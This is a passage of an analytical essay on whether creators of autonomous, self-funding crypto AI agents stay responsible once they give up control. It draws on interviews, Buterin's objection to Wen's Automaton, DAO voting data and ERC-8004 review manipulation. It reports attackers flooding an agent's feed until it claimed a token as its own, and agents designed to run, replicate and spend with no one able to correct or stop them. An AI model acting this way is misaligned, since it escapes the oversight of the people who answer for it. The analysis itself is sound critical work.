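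A person known to control a large cryptocurrency wallet is a target for kidnappers and blackmailers, because anyone who obtains the private key can take the money and nobody can reverse the transfer. Governments can also put pressure on a named creator, for example to cut off payments to a dissident or to silence an agent that publishes criticism. An anonymous creator is harder for criminals and governments to reach. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) had trouble recruiting interviewees for *Trustless Autonomy*, partly because many people in this field guard their privacy and don't publish contact details.

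Giving up control can protect other people as well as the creator. A creator who cannot move an agent's money cannot steal it or be forced to hand it over. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents meant to outlive their principals, describes a public blockchain as offering funds that are paid out according to rules, without anyone's permission. Donors to an agent that gives grants to journalists might want this because the creator could not take the money or drop a journalist whose articles the creator disliked. The donors would not need to find out whether the creator was honest. On this view, giving up control is itself a responsible act, like a charity treasurer putting the reserves where no single officer can touch them.

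The danger of extortion is a better argument for anonymity when the creator has kept the keys than when the creator has given them up. Giving up the keys deters a kidnapper only if he believes that the creator cannot pay, so the creator has to be able to prove it. A creator who can prove it has less reason to hide from kidnappers, though perhaps as much reason to hide from a government that objects to the launch itself.

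### What builders told interviewers

Hu and colleagues asked people why they build these agents. They held 13 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with people who had experience deploying "decentralised" agents, which run on blockchains and in TEEs so that outsiders cannot easily interfere. The interviewees included five developers, three founders or co-founders and two researchers. Hu and colleagues also transcribed ten public talks and panels, mostly from a 2025 summit on agents and Ethereum.

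The main motive they found was trust, by which the interviewees largely meant distrust of other people. One developer said that buyers trust an agent with its own private keys because no human can dump its tokens on the market. Another claimed that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". A third thought that the only way to relieve fears of a back door was to run the agent in a TEE and prove each decision cryptographically. The creator of a blockchain social app valued continuity, since an agent keeps carrying out a policy while people come and go.

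The interviewees also described problems with what they had built. Hu and colleagues call the central one a governance dilemma, because makers who cannot tamper with an agent also cannot repair it when its language model makes mistakes. On Spore.fun, attackers filled an agent's social media feed with posts about a token until the agent identified the token as its own. The creator of the social app said its agents made public posts that broke the community's norms, and nobody could delete them. A kill switch would help, but users would have to trust whoever held it, which would defeat the purpose of making the agent tamper-proof. Builders had not fully anticipated many of these problems before deployment.

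This is good evidence of builders' reasons but weaker evidence that those reasons are sound. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that most participants came through personal networks and were mainly developers and industry pioneers. Five of the thirteen worked for providers of decentralised computing or infrastructure, so they had something to sell, and the list of participants includes nobody described as a token buyer or an injured party. The paper also attributes supporters' trust in Truth Terminal to the absence of human operators who could manipulate the agent, but Ayrey had the log-ins and chose among the model's outputs, so supporters were trusting a person whether they knew it or not.

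### The excuse as an argument

A creator who says "I can't control it any more" is offering an argument:

1. A person is responsible for what a system does only if they control it.
2. The creator does not control the agent now.
3. Therefore the creator is not responsible for what the agent does now.

The conclusion follows only if "control" refers to the same time in both premises. Premise 2 is about the time of the harm, so premise 1 has to mean that only control at that time counts. That is false. A driver who passes out drunk does not control the car when it hits somebody, but we still blame them for hitting that person because they chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing. They trace responsibility for something a person could not control back to an earlier act the person could control, provided they could have foreseen that kind of harm.

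Launching an agent is an earlier act of this sort. The creator chooses the model, writes the prompt, funds the wallet and decides whether anyone will be able to intervene later. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his firm's key-management system can let a single key, several signers or a DAO vote control an agent's updates. A creator who has such options but no control over the agent chose that arrangement.

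Foreseeability is the more difficult condition. Tracing requires only that the creator could foresee the kind of harm, not the particular tip that Lobstar Wilde sent, which nobody could have predicted. Since aixbt's loss in 2025, if not earlier, anyone who gives an agent a wallet can know that it may pay the wrong person. But the condition would be too easy to meet if the creator only had to foresee that something may go wrong, since that is true of everything. A more reasonable test is which harms a careful person would have expected and which precautions would have taken little money or effort. A creator who capped daily spending, tested the agent against hostile messages and told buyers plainly that nobody could step in bears less responsibility than one who did none of this.

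Tracing also weakens with time. An agent's behaviour may have little to do with what its creator wrote after twenty years of new memories and replacement models, the kind of drift that Hu and Fangting describe. The creator is still responsible for launching something that nobody could correct, but it would be odd to blame them for each later payment as if they had ordered it.

Ordinary people seem to hold developers responsible even for what an autonomous AI does. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants who gave the AI the leading causal role still tended to hold its developer causally responsible. They judged the developer about equally whether the developer had ignored evaluation results for profit or had never run the evaluations. These intuitions could be wrong. The developer's failing also concerned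 evaluations rather than giving up the system's keys, so the experiments are only indirect evidence on whether giving up control ends responsibility.

A creator who has given up all control may still profit. Suppose quill has sealed every part of Magpie and kept only the 6 per cent of the token supply, which is worth $120,000 on paper if the whole supply is worth $2 million. Now suppose Magpie praises a forgery and a follower loses $40,000 buying it. Repairing a loss often takes money rather than control, so quill can sell some tokens to compensate the follower even though quill cannot change Magpie. It would also be unfair for quill to collect the gains from a risk that other people bear. Holding tokens is not enough on its own to make someone responsible, since ordinary buyers hold them too. But quill also launched Magpie, and keeping the tokens makes it hard to claim that quill has no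 further connection to it.

Premise 2 is also often false. One developer told Hu and colleagues that somebody else had issued the token connected with an agent, but "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". The developer presumably meant that they control whether the agent keeps running. Whether or not the developer is right about the law, the moral reasoning is sound, because a person who can stop a harm without much sacrifice and lets it continue bears some responsibility for it.

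Another interviewee said his team had added a kill switch to Spore.fun, so that the server stops running an agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites the same platform as one where no human can intervene to stop the agents. Both statements could be true if the switch is automatic and nobody can trigger it manually. But whoever set the switch to respond to a falling market value could probably have made it respond to evidence of fraud too.

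### Responsibility gaps and many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more serious argument in 2004, when he coined the term "responsibility gap". As Krook explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias began with the traditional rule that manufacturers are responsible for defects in their products. He argued that this rule seems unfair when a machine acts in ways its manufacturer could not foresee or control, so society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do.

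*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) distinguishes four forms of the responsibility gap, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Roughly, there may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain what happened, nobody who has to answer to the public, or nobody who sees preventing the next harm as their job. One form can occur without the others. For example, Lobstar Wilde's developer may deserve little blame for a freak transfer and still be the only person who can explain it.

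Matthias's argument is about machines that can surprise their makers, which is a matter of intelligence autonomy. The creators' excuse depends mostly on execution autonomy, which somebody had to build in. A manufacturer can still recall a learning machine that surprises it, but a creator who seals an agent gives up that ability. If Magpie buys a forgery once, through behavior that no reasonable test would have revealed, Matthias's argument may excuse quill. The argument has much less force if Magpie keeps paying the same forger every day for a year because quill left nobody able to stop it.

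The agent cannot be held responsible in its creator's place, at least for now. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said that agents "lack a body to experience pain", and another said that nobody can punish or reward a probabilistic model as they would a human player. Emptying an agent's wallet might change what it does next, but the person harmed would still have nobody who understands their complaint.

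The problem of many hands is a different difficulty, which Bovens describes as that of telling who contributed what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 when writing about public officials. Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing, and also warned of people blaming the computer and of firms owning software while disclaiming liability for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites her in warning that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse "as to lose its bite".

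*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) goes further, arguing that when an agent built from many people's components causes harm, the causes are spread across developers, platform operators and the people who maintain its add-on skills, in proportions that nobody designed. It concludes that no party passes the threshold for culpability. This does not follow from the number of contributors alone, because responsibility is not a fixed amount divided among the people who share it. If three people push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough, each of them is to blame for pushing. The argument is stronger where each contributor did something harmless and could not have known what the others were doing.

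*Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds responsibility especially hard to assign when agents set off one another's behaviour, because owners, users and designers have each contributed and none of them chose the result. The same may be true of Spore.fun's later generations, which token holders and traders both shape.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees about procedures in which several people each judge the options, such as job candidates, against several criteria. If such a procedure always leaves someone responsible for the outcome and never fragments responsibility (roughly, by making different people responsible for different features of the outcome), then it must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the decision. A group that governs an agent by votes of this kind should therefore expect outcomes for which no one is responsible, fragmented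 responsibility, or both. Fragmentation is the lesser problem, because an injured person can at least ask each contributor about their own part.

"Many hands" is a poor description of most of the known agents, though. One person chose Magpie's model, prompt, host and token, and a single company was behind Freysa. When one person or a small team arranges for responsibility to be spread, they are responsible for that arrangement, and outsiders can ask why they made it. Governments can also refuse to accept the gap in responsibility. Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, keeps organisations accountable for what their agents do, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), but this works only if there is an organisation behind the agent.

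### Nakamoto, open-source authors and abandoned animals

People who defend an absent creator can point to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. Nakamoto launched the network in January 2009, stopped posting publicly at the end of 2010, and fell silent in 2011 after handing maintenance of the code to a named developer, Gavin Andresen. Estimates put Nakamoto's holdings at about a million bitcoin, almost none of which has ever moved. Bitcoin kept working, and few people think Nakamoto wronged anyone by leaving.

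Nakamoto's departure from Bitcoin shows that a creator can leave a financial system decently, but Nakamoto left behind people who could repair it. Anyone could read the code, other programmers were already changing it, and everyone who ran a node could decide whether to install the changes. A sealed agent has no one who can repair it. Bitcoin's software also follows fixed rules and has no money of its own to spend, so it does not choose whom to pay. Nakamoto's untouched coins make it easier to believe that Nakamoto left, but they do not prove it, because whoever has the keys could still sell them.

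Open-source developers publish code that anyone may use, usually under a licence that disclaims any warranty. We do not normally blame them for what strangers do with it, because each stranger decides to run the program and can inspect or change it first. This comparison is fair for someone who writes a framework such as ElizaOS, but not for someone who launches a particular agent, because that person chose to run it with a particular prompt and real money. The comparison is also weaker if the developer keeps a channel to the running copies, for instance if the copies regularly download updates from the developer's repository.

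Hu and Fangting extend their comparison with feral animals to the law, which they say assigns accountability by classifying the animal. Owners answer for domestic animals, nobody owns a wild animal until somebody captures it, and many places make abandonment a crime to enforce the boundary between the two categories. Once an animal is feral, no one is responsible for the harm it does, and the public bears it. The harm can be large even if nothing malfunctions. They cite an estimate that free-ranging cats kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the United States through ordinary hunting. An agent that makes money by exploiting careless traders would likewise cause harm while working well.

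The animal comparison supports tracing better than it supports the creators' excuse. Someone who leaves a dog by the motorway has lost control of it, and losing control in that way is what they did wrong. Hu and Fangting note that the analogy fails in one respect, because a state can kill feral animals as a last resort but may have no way to stop an agent on infrastructure built to be unstoppable. It also fails in a way that counts against creators, because an agent's creator, unlike a dog's owner, picked its model, wrote its aims and could have included a way to stop it. The comparison fits much less well when a creator dies without warning, because dying is not abandonment. We can still ask whether that person made arrangements beforehand, such as naming an heir.

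### Buterin's objection to self-funding agents

The dispute became public in February 2026, when the developer Sigil Wen announced an open-source agent template called the Automaton. He said it could earn its own existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes a program that wakes at set intervals, checks its wallet and looks for tasks. It economises when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can use stablecoins to buy servers and model access from Wen's Conway Cloud, which requires no account or identity check. *Web4 Outlook* (Wu Shuo Blockchain, 2026) reports that Wen's plan allows for agents whose creators have "disappeared".

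Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, replied two days later: "Bro, this is wrong." His main objection was that such agents lengthen what he calls the feedback distance between humans and AIs. The longer people take to see and correct what a system does, the further it can go in a direction nobody wants. In Magpie's case, if a bad instruction wastes $500 a day, a weekly check limits the loss to about $3,500, but if nobody ever checks, the whole $300,000 is lost. Buterin thinks today's agents mostly produce low-quality content. His larger worry is that more powerful ones risk "an irreversible anti-human outcome".

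He also denied that the Automaton was sovereign, because it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* quotes him as accusing Wen of encouraging the idea that "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored". This objection is consistent with his complaint that the agent is too far from human control, because a model provider can cut off an agent that nobody is supervising. The provider may not even know that the agent exists, if it sees only a reseller's account.

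Wen defended the project in an interview on the day of Buterin's post. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he argued that autonomous AI is coming anyway and is safer to develop in the open, where a community can watch, than behind closed doors. This has some force as a reason to publish the template, but it is a weaker answer to Buterin, because being able to watch an agent does not mean being able to correct it. Wen was also vague about which money-making strategies were working, saying that successful agents, like human traders, do not advertise their methods. So outsiders can read the template but may not learn what the agents built from it are doing.

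Wen's manifesto partly addresses the reliance on large companies. Cookie (2026), in *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency*, quotes its claim that the best open-source models trail the leading ones by only a few months, and lists Kimi K2.5, an openly downloadable model, among those on Conway Cloud. An agent could therefore stop using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and accept somewhat weaker performance, but it would still depend on Conway Cloud unless it found another host.

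Christopher reports another reply, from Nader Dabit, who works in developer relations and argued that crypto has always advanced through people releasing strange experiments before anyone understood their value. Christopher wants more such experiments, in controlled settings. That seems right, but by asking for controlled settings he concedes much of Buterin's point, because somebody can end an experiment in a controlled setting.

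Wen's case shows how easily a creator of "independent" agents remains involved. In the interview he said he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, agents were using them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He also said that thousands of automatons were checking the code repository for new versions and deciding for themselves whether to upgrade. If so, whoever maintains the repository can offer those agents new code. Many of them were also running on Wen's money at that point. He resembles an open-source programmer in that he wrote a template, but he was also paying for servers and could have stopped some of the agents by not paying, despite the manifesto's claims about human permission.

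### A creator can be nameless and still present

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* mentions two ways an agent can end up without an identifiable owner. The owner may die while the agent keeps operating, or someone may deliberately hide their control behind anonymous shell companies. The two cases look much the same to outsiders, but they are morally very different because a hidden owner can still act and has deliberately avoided being asked to, while a dead owner may leave nobody who can.

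Anonymity and absence should therefore be judged separately. Nakamoto was pseudonymous throughout, but was actively involved for about two years. In August 2010 somebody exploited a bug to create about 184 billion bitcoin, though the total was never meant to exceed 21 million. Nakamoto released corrected software within hours, and once enough of the network had adopted it, the false coins disappeared from the accepted record. The repair required someone who understood the system, answered quickly and could persuade others to install the fix, but it didn't require Nakamoto's legal name. The developer of aixbt also gave an explanation under a pseudonym.

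A pseudonymous creator can also sign messages with the same private key over many years, so that readers know they are dealing with the same person. After a loss, the creator can publish the agent's logs and use their own tokens to refund victims. They can also hand the work to somebody else before leaving. Losing a pseudonym that has built up years of goodwill is a real penalty, but it may be small compared with a stolen fortune.

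Knowing a creator's legal name does not guarantee an explanation or a repair. A named creator may have died, may have destroyed the only key, or may decline to answer, as Ayrey did with Ettinger's questions. A pseudonymous creator who can still stop the agent and has set aside money for losses would often be more useful to a buyer than a famous one who has permanently given up control of it and left.

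Anonymity can also hurt honest creators. Cookie describes the theft of about $50,000 in fee income and the rights to later fees from DAIMON, a token project connected with the Web 4.0 craze. Many people suspected the developer of taking part, and the matter was still unsettled when Cookie wrote. An innocent developer who has neither a long record under one pseudonym nor a legal name at stake can do little more than deny such suspicions.

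## Can a public ledger take the place of governance?

Some people argue that AI agents don't need a responsible person behind them. In their view, people demand accountability because others hide what they do and break their promises, and a public ledger prevents both. Anyone can see every payment an agent makes, and nobody can change the code of a smart contract that has no admin key. They conclude that a buyer who can check everything has no reason to ask who is behind the agent.

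A public ledger can take the place of governance in some simple arrangements. A smart contract might have a single rule, which sends a tenth of whatever arrives to address A and the rest to address B. A sender can read the rule beforehand and check afterwards that it was followed, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. Allen and colleagues describe the wider ambition as making bad behaviour either mathematically impossible or too expensive, with as little reliance as possible on courts, intermediaries and vague promises. But that requires somebody to specify in advance exactly what counts as bad behaviour. The line quill added to Magpie's prompt, "Support emerging artists", is not nearly that exact, and people give such tasks to a language model because they cannot write the exact rule.

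### What the ledger records and what it leaves out

Ethereum's ledger records the time, sender, recipient and amount of every payment. It also holds the balance and number of tokens at each address, and the code of every smart contract. The code is stored in a form made for machines, so readers usually rely on a website such as Etherscan, which compiles the source code a project publishes and checks that the result matches the code on the blockchain. The ledger includes votes if people cast them through a smart contract. Many groups instead vote on Snapshot, a free platform off the ledger, and Allen and colleagues note that trusted signers often manage the group's money.

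The ledger does not contain the agent's prompt, the messages the agent read, the model's reply or any human instructions. It also does not show who made a signature or controls an address, and one person can create a thousand addresses in a few minutes.

Some projects try to fill these gaps by also writing a model's inputs and outputs to the ledger. Allen and colleagues think this achieves little, because blockchains "make transactions transparent, not reasoning". If somebody records that model X received question Y and gave answer Z, the ledger protects that record from later alteration, even if it is false. It does not establish that X produced Z, since whoever made the record could have typed anything. Proving that takes a TEE or computationally intensive cryptography, and even then readers would know which model had answered but not whether to trust the answer. A permanent record of every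 published Truth Terminal post would still have left out the drafts that Ayrey did not choose.

A record that nobody can alter can still help show that a file or text has not changed since it was recorded. An organisation that releases a model for open download can publish a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that users can check that their copy is authentic. A creator could also publish a hash of an agent's prompt at launch and reveal the prompt if a dispute arose. Anyone could then confirm that the prompt was the original, but they would need separate proof that the server had been running it.

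*Agent-to-Agent Finance* lists what people in a market need to know once software can start payments: who authorised the action, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose, whether the service arrived, and how to reconstruct the events. For an ordinary transfer, the ledger records the counterparty's address and some dates and amounts that help reconstruct the events. It usually doesn't record the mandate or whether the service arrived.

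### A promise to give a tenth to charity

A hypothetical agent sells research reports and promises a tenth of its revenue to charity. After a year, the ledger shows 1,000 payments into its address, totaling $200,000, and $20,000 sent to an address that Etherscan labels with the name of a children's charity.

An outsider can confirm that these transfers happened, when they happened and that they are final. The average payment was $200, and the outgoing $20,000 is exactly a tenth of the visible receipts. Anybody can repeat the check tomorrow without asking permission, which is more than most companies offer when they advertise their donations. But the check leaves several questions open:

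- Did the payments come from customers, or from the creator's own wallets?
- Were they revenue? A sale, a loan and an investment can look the same.
- Was this all the revenue? The agent may have other addresses, use another blockchain or take card payments.
- Does the charity control the labelled address? The label belongs to the website and is not part of the ledger.
- Did the customers receive reports, and were the reports any good?
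- Did the agent send the donation by itself, or did the creator order it the day before a journalist's deadline?

Faking customers can be cheap. Suppose only 100 of the payments, worth $20,000 in total, were genuine. For each of the other 900, the creator sends the agent $200, and the agent gives $20 to the charity and pays $180 to a "data supplier" that the creator also owns. The creator then reuses the $180 for the next payment. This costs the creator $18,000 in donations and makes the agent's revenue look ten times as large as it is. The charity gains, but the creator may gain too if the apparent sales raise the price of a token issued in the agent's name. If the creator also owns the address labelled as the charity's, the scheme costs only transaction fees.

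A smart contract that automatically diverted a tenth of all receipts would guarantee the percentage and settle who sent the donation, but it would leave every other question on the list open. A person could learn more by phoning the charity to ask whether the address is its own and by asking ten customers to show their reports. Analysts can also trace where the customers' wallets got their first funds. If 900 of the wallets were first funded from one address, that would be suspicious but not proof, because an exchange also sends first funds to many unrelated people.

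### Which parts of governance the ledger performs

Governing an agent involves at least setting rules, monitoring, explaining, correcting, punishing and compensating. The ledger is most useful for enforcing rules that people have set. Allen and colleagues think blockchains are well suited to enforcing spending caps and limits on the rate of transactions. A cap on the number of tokens per transfer would probably have stopped Lobstar Wilde's six-figure mistake. But somebody still has to choose the cap, and most caps would allow small payments like quill's.

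A public ledger gives everyone the same information for monitoring at the same time, almost free of charge. People still have to look at it, and often they have little reason to. If 5,000 token holders each have $40 at stake, it makes no sense for any one of them to spend a day tracing wallets, even though the group has $200,000 to lose. Software can do part of the work. Allen and colleagues suggest "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when its spending suddenly accelerates, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a panic. Because a busy day can trigger a circuit breaker as easily as a theft can, somebody has to investigate and decide whether to switch the agent back on.

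A public ledger records transfers but not the reasons for them. After the losses at aixbt and Lobstar Wilde, everyone could see the transfers, but people still had to wait for the developers to say what had gone wrong.

Wrongful payments are harder to correct on a public ledger than in ordinary finance because the ledger makes payments final by design. Allen and colleagues point out that the operator of a conventional platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, while a decentralised system has no such operator. Designers can add an admin key for emergencies, or an issuer may freeze the stablecoins, but then a person or company is making the correction.

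Smart contracts can carry out one kind of punishment even when the creator is anonymous. The creator deposits money, and the contract takes it away, or "slashes" it, after a specified breach. If cheating would gain the creator $G$, and the contract would detect it and take the deposit $D$ with probability $p$, the deposit deters a creator who cares only about money when

$$pD > G.$$

To deter a breach that would gain $20,000 and has an even chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $40,000. This answers the complaint that nobody can punish an anonymous creator, but only if the contract can detect the breach. The contract can detect that a donation did not arrive on time, but it needs an outside service, called an oracle, to judge whether a report was worthless. An oracle can guarantee where information came from but not that the information is right.

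The same deposit could pay compensation if the contract can identify the victims and their losses. That might work for customers who paid and received no refund by an agreed date. It would not work for the follower who lost $40,000 on a forgery that Magpie had praised, because the follower bought it from someone else and nothing on the ledger links the praise to the purchase.

### Voting with tokens

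Creators who want to hand over the remaining decisions often hand them to token holders, usually with one vote per token. Suppose an agent's token has a supply of 100 million. Wallets linked to the creator hold 12 million, and other holders cast 8 million votes. If the creator votes with everything, the creator's share of the votes cast is

$$\frac{12}{12+8} = 60\%.$$

The creator can truthfully claim to hold only 12 per cent of the tokens and still win every vote. The other holders own 88 million tokens but voted with only about 9 per cent of them, and they would need nearly 14 per cent to defeat the creator. They may also be unaware of the problem. If the creator's 12 million tokens are spread across 50 wallets, the result looks like broad support.

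Low turnout and concentrated holdings are normal even in large, well-funded DAOs. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 active Ethereum DAOs chosen for the size of their treasuries. In 39 of them (81.3 per cent), the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. In the 36 DAOs where holders must register before voting, they had registered an average of 21 per cent of outstanding tokens (those released and not held in the treasury). This is partly because people leave their tokens with exchanges or lend them out, and the exchanges and lending services often cannot register them or face pressure not to. When the exchange Binance registered to vote in one DAO in 2022, a public outcry made it withdraw.

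Other studies also find that ownership and voting power are concentrated. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that voters who each have more than 5 per cent of the total vote on a proposal control 76.2 per cent of the voting power in decisions. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) finds Gini coefficients above 0.99 for token ownership in four well-known DAOs, on a scale where 0 means everyone holds the same amount and 1 means one holder has everything. These studies count wallets rather than people. One person with 50 wallets makes ownership look more equal than it is, and an exchange that holds tokens for thousands of customers in one wallet makes it look less equal.

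Most of these DAOs govern financial software, so they are indirect evidence about AI agents. One of the 48, Botto, is closer to the subject. It is a program that makes pictures with AI, and its token holders vote on which ones to sell. They had registered about 34 per cent of all Botto tokens, a higher share than in most of the other DAOs. The share may well be lower for a small agent with an anonymous creator, but nobody seems to have measured it.

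DAOs have tried to fix token voting, but each fix has created a new problem. An outsider can buy enough tokens to win a vote and then sell them. Pahari and colleagues cite a review of 28 attacks on DAOs in which ten attackers bought voting rights on the open market to steal the treasury. Some DAOs therefore require voters to lock up their tokens, for as long as four years to get the most votes, and none of those in the study had suffered this kind of attack. But holders who don't want to wait hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them and takes over the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53 per cent of the voting power in the DAO Curve.

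Quadratic voting tries to help small holders by giving each wallet votes equal to the square root of its tokens. A creator can defeat it by splitting the tokens up. If $c$ tokens sit in one wallet, they carry $\sqrt{c}$ votes, but if the creator spreads them evenly over $k$ wallets, they carry

$$k\sqrt{\frac{c}{k}} = \sqrt{kc}.$$

Under quadratic voting, a holder of 12 million tokens has about 3,464 votes with one wallet, but about 34,641, ten times as many, if the tokens are split evenly across a hundred wallets. Quadratic voting therefore only works if somebody checks that each voter is a different person. Goldfinch, a DAO that does check identities, had a registration rate of 0.43 per cent.

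A vote can change a smart contract automatically, but not a prompt on somebody's server. Allen and colleagues note that when an AI model runs off the ledger, the result of a vote is not enforced automatically, so someone with access has to carry it out. The follower who bought the forgery may also own no tokens and so have no vote. Paying $40,000 in compensation would shrink the assets behind the token holders' own investment, and although they might approve it for the sake of Magpie's reputation, they are not obliged to.

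### How people reversed The DAO's loss

In 2016, an investment fund on Ethereum called The DAO tested whether fixed code could replace managers. Investors sent ether to a smart contract and received tokens, which they were meant to use to vote on the projects the contract would finance. The code was supposed to contain all the terms of the deal.

The code allowed members to withdraw their share into a new fund, but it sent the ether before reducing the member's balance. An attacker used a program that requested the withdrawal again as soon as it received ether. If the attacker's balance was 100 ether, for example, the contract would send 100, receive a second request before it had set the balance to zero, and send another 100, repeating the cycle. Programmers call this flaw reentrancy. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), a paper on measuring how decentralised DAOs are, mentions it among the technical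 flaws that researchers studied after The DAO's failure.

Every step followed the published code, and the ledger recorded each one accurately, so anyone could watch the fund drain away. By luck, The DAO's own rules kept withdrawn ether in the new fund for several weeks, which gave people time to argue. Ethereum's developers then released new network software with a one-off exception that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw their money. The transfer took effect without a signature from the attacker's key because most of those who ran the network installed the new software. A minority objected that a ledger is of little use if a majority can undo transactions it dislikes, and they kept running the old software. Their version of the ledger, without the transfer, became Ethereum Classic. Pahari and colleagues cite the split as an example of what can happen when people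 change a blockchain by informal agreement, without a formal vote, despite deep disagreement.

A ledger's payments are final only while most of the people who run it choose not to reverse them. In The DAO's case, those people, rather than the unchanging code, set a new rule, defended it in public, corrected the loss and compensated the investors. Bitcoin's repair in 2010 also depended on people installing new software.

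The owner of a robbed AI agent is unlikely to get the same help. The DAO held such a large share of all ether that its loss mattered to the whole network, but hardly anybody would split a blockchain to recover Lobstar Wilde's $441,000. The stolen ether also stayed in place for weeks, whereas a thief can usually sell or move an agent's tokens within minutes.

### Registering agents and reviewing them

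When no one can be held responsible for an agent, a buyer might at least judge it by its past conduct. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for "trustless agents", is the main attempt to put such a track record on the ledger. Its contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Standards of this kind are still immature. *Toward Web 4.0* found that only 2 of the 13 made directly for AI agents had reached final status.

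Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, explain that ERC-8004 has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which its owner can sell, and a link to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry stores scores with short tags for what they measure, such as "uptime". Any address can leave a score, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. A reviewer can revoke a score, but the record of it remains. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a checker might repeat the task and lose a deposit if their verdict is wrong, or a proof might show which program ran.

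An entry in the Identity Registry leads to an address and a file, and the person behind them can remain anonymous. Reviews are attached to the agent's number, so whoever buys the identity token presumably gets the reputation too. A creator could build a good record and then sell the token to someone who intends to cheat customers.

By 13 May 2026, people had registered 173,473 agents on three blockchains: about 90,000 on BNB Smart Chain, 51,000 on Base and 32,000 on Ethereum. Most were placeholders. Xiong and colleagues found that only 4 per cent of the agents on BNB Smart Chain, 15 per cent on Base and 3 per cent on Ethereum had a valid file declaring at least one service. They also found no working Validation Registry, which was meant to provide the most demanding of the planned checks, on any of the three main networks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026)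 likewise describes this registry as "not yet meaningfully populated".

That left the reviews, which numbered about 155,000. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of them included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had sent a stablecoin payment of the type agents' services commonly accept. The rest may have paid in some other way or never used the agents they reviewed.

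Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers (Sybils) by tracing the address that first funded each reviewer's wallet and grouping reviewers who shared a source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as fake | Rated agents with no reviews left after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

As with the charity's customers, a common funder suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, so these percentages may include some honest reviewers. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, leaving the same scores and tags, which looks much more like software than satisfied customers. Among agents that also had other reviews, the suspect reviews raised the median agent's average score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

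The arithmetic explains why manipulation is easy. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the contract permits almost any number as a score. If an agent has $n$ ratings with average $m$, one further rating of

$$(n+1)\tau - nm$$

moves the average to any target $\tau$. An agent with ten ratings averaging 60 needs a single rating of 390 to reach 90. If a website ignored scores above 100, a manipulator would need

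$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau - m}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil$$

perfect scores, or 30 in this case. At the median cost on Base of $0.0027 per review, that comes to about eight cents. Most agents have so few ratings that the median one needs only a single perfect score to reach 90. The rule against reviewing one's own agent is also no obstacle, because the owner can open another wallet.

The sums at stake were tiny too. Xiong and colleagues estimate that the median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments and the average agent $16.74. They did not investigate whether anybody lost money by trusting a false score. The danger arises mainly if larger sums follow. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer payments between agents, warns that a program that decides whether to pay directly from a score may risk any amount, since the registry sets no limit.

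ERC-8004 does not present the plain average as a measure of trust. It warns about fake reviewers and relies on separate services to filter them out, but Xiong and colleagues found that the layer of reviewer reputations this requires did not yet exist. They recommend using medians, tying each review to a payment or task, and limiting the influence of any one funder. These changes would help, but a creator can still pay their own agent as a customer, as in the charity example, and get the money back. Allen and colleagues raise a more basic problem. The usual ways of making reputation systems workable amount to establishing trusted authorities, which "trustless" agents were supposed to make unnecessary. An agent also gets a bad reputation only after someone has been harmed, and an anonymous operator can escape that reputation by registering a new agent.

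### Linking a pseudonym to a person

Creators who rely on a pseudonym may be easier to identify than they expect. In the preprint *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify the person behind an online account from its posts. For most tests, they report recall, the share of findable people whom the system correctly identifies, and precision, the share of its guesses that are right. The system may decline to guess.

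In the first test, the researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and wrongly named 25. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

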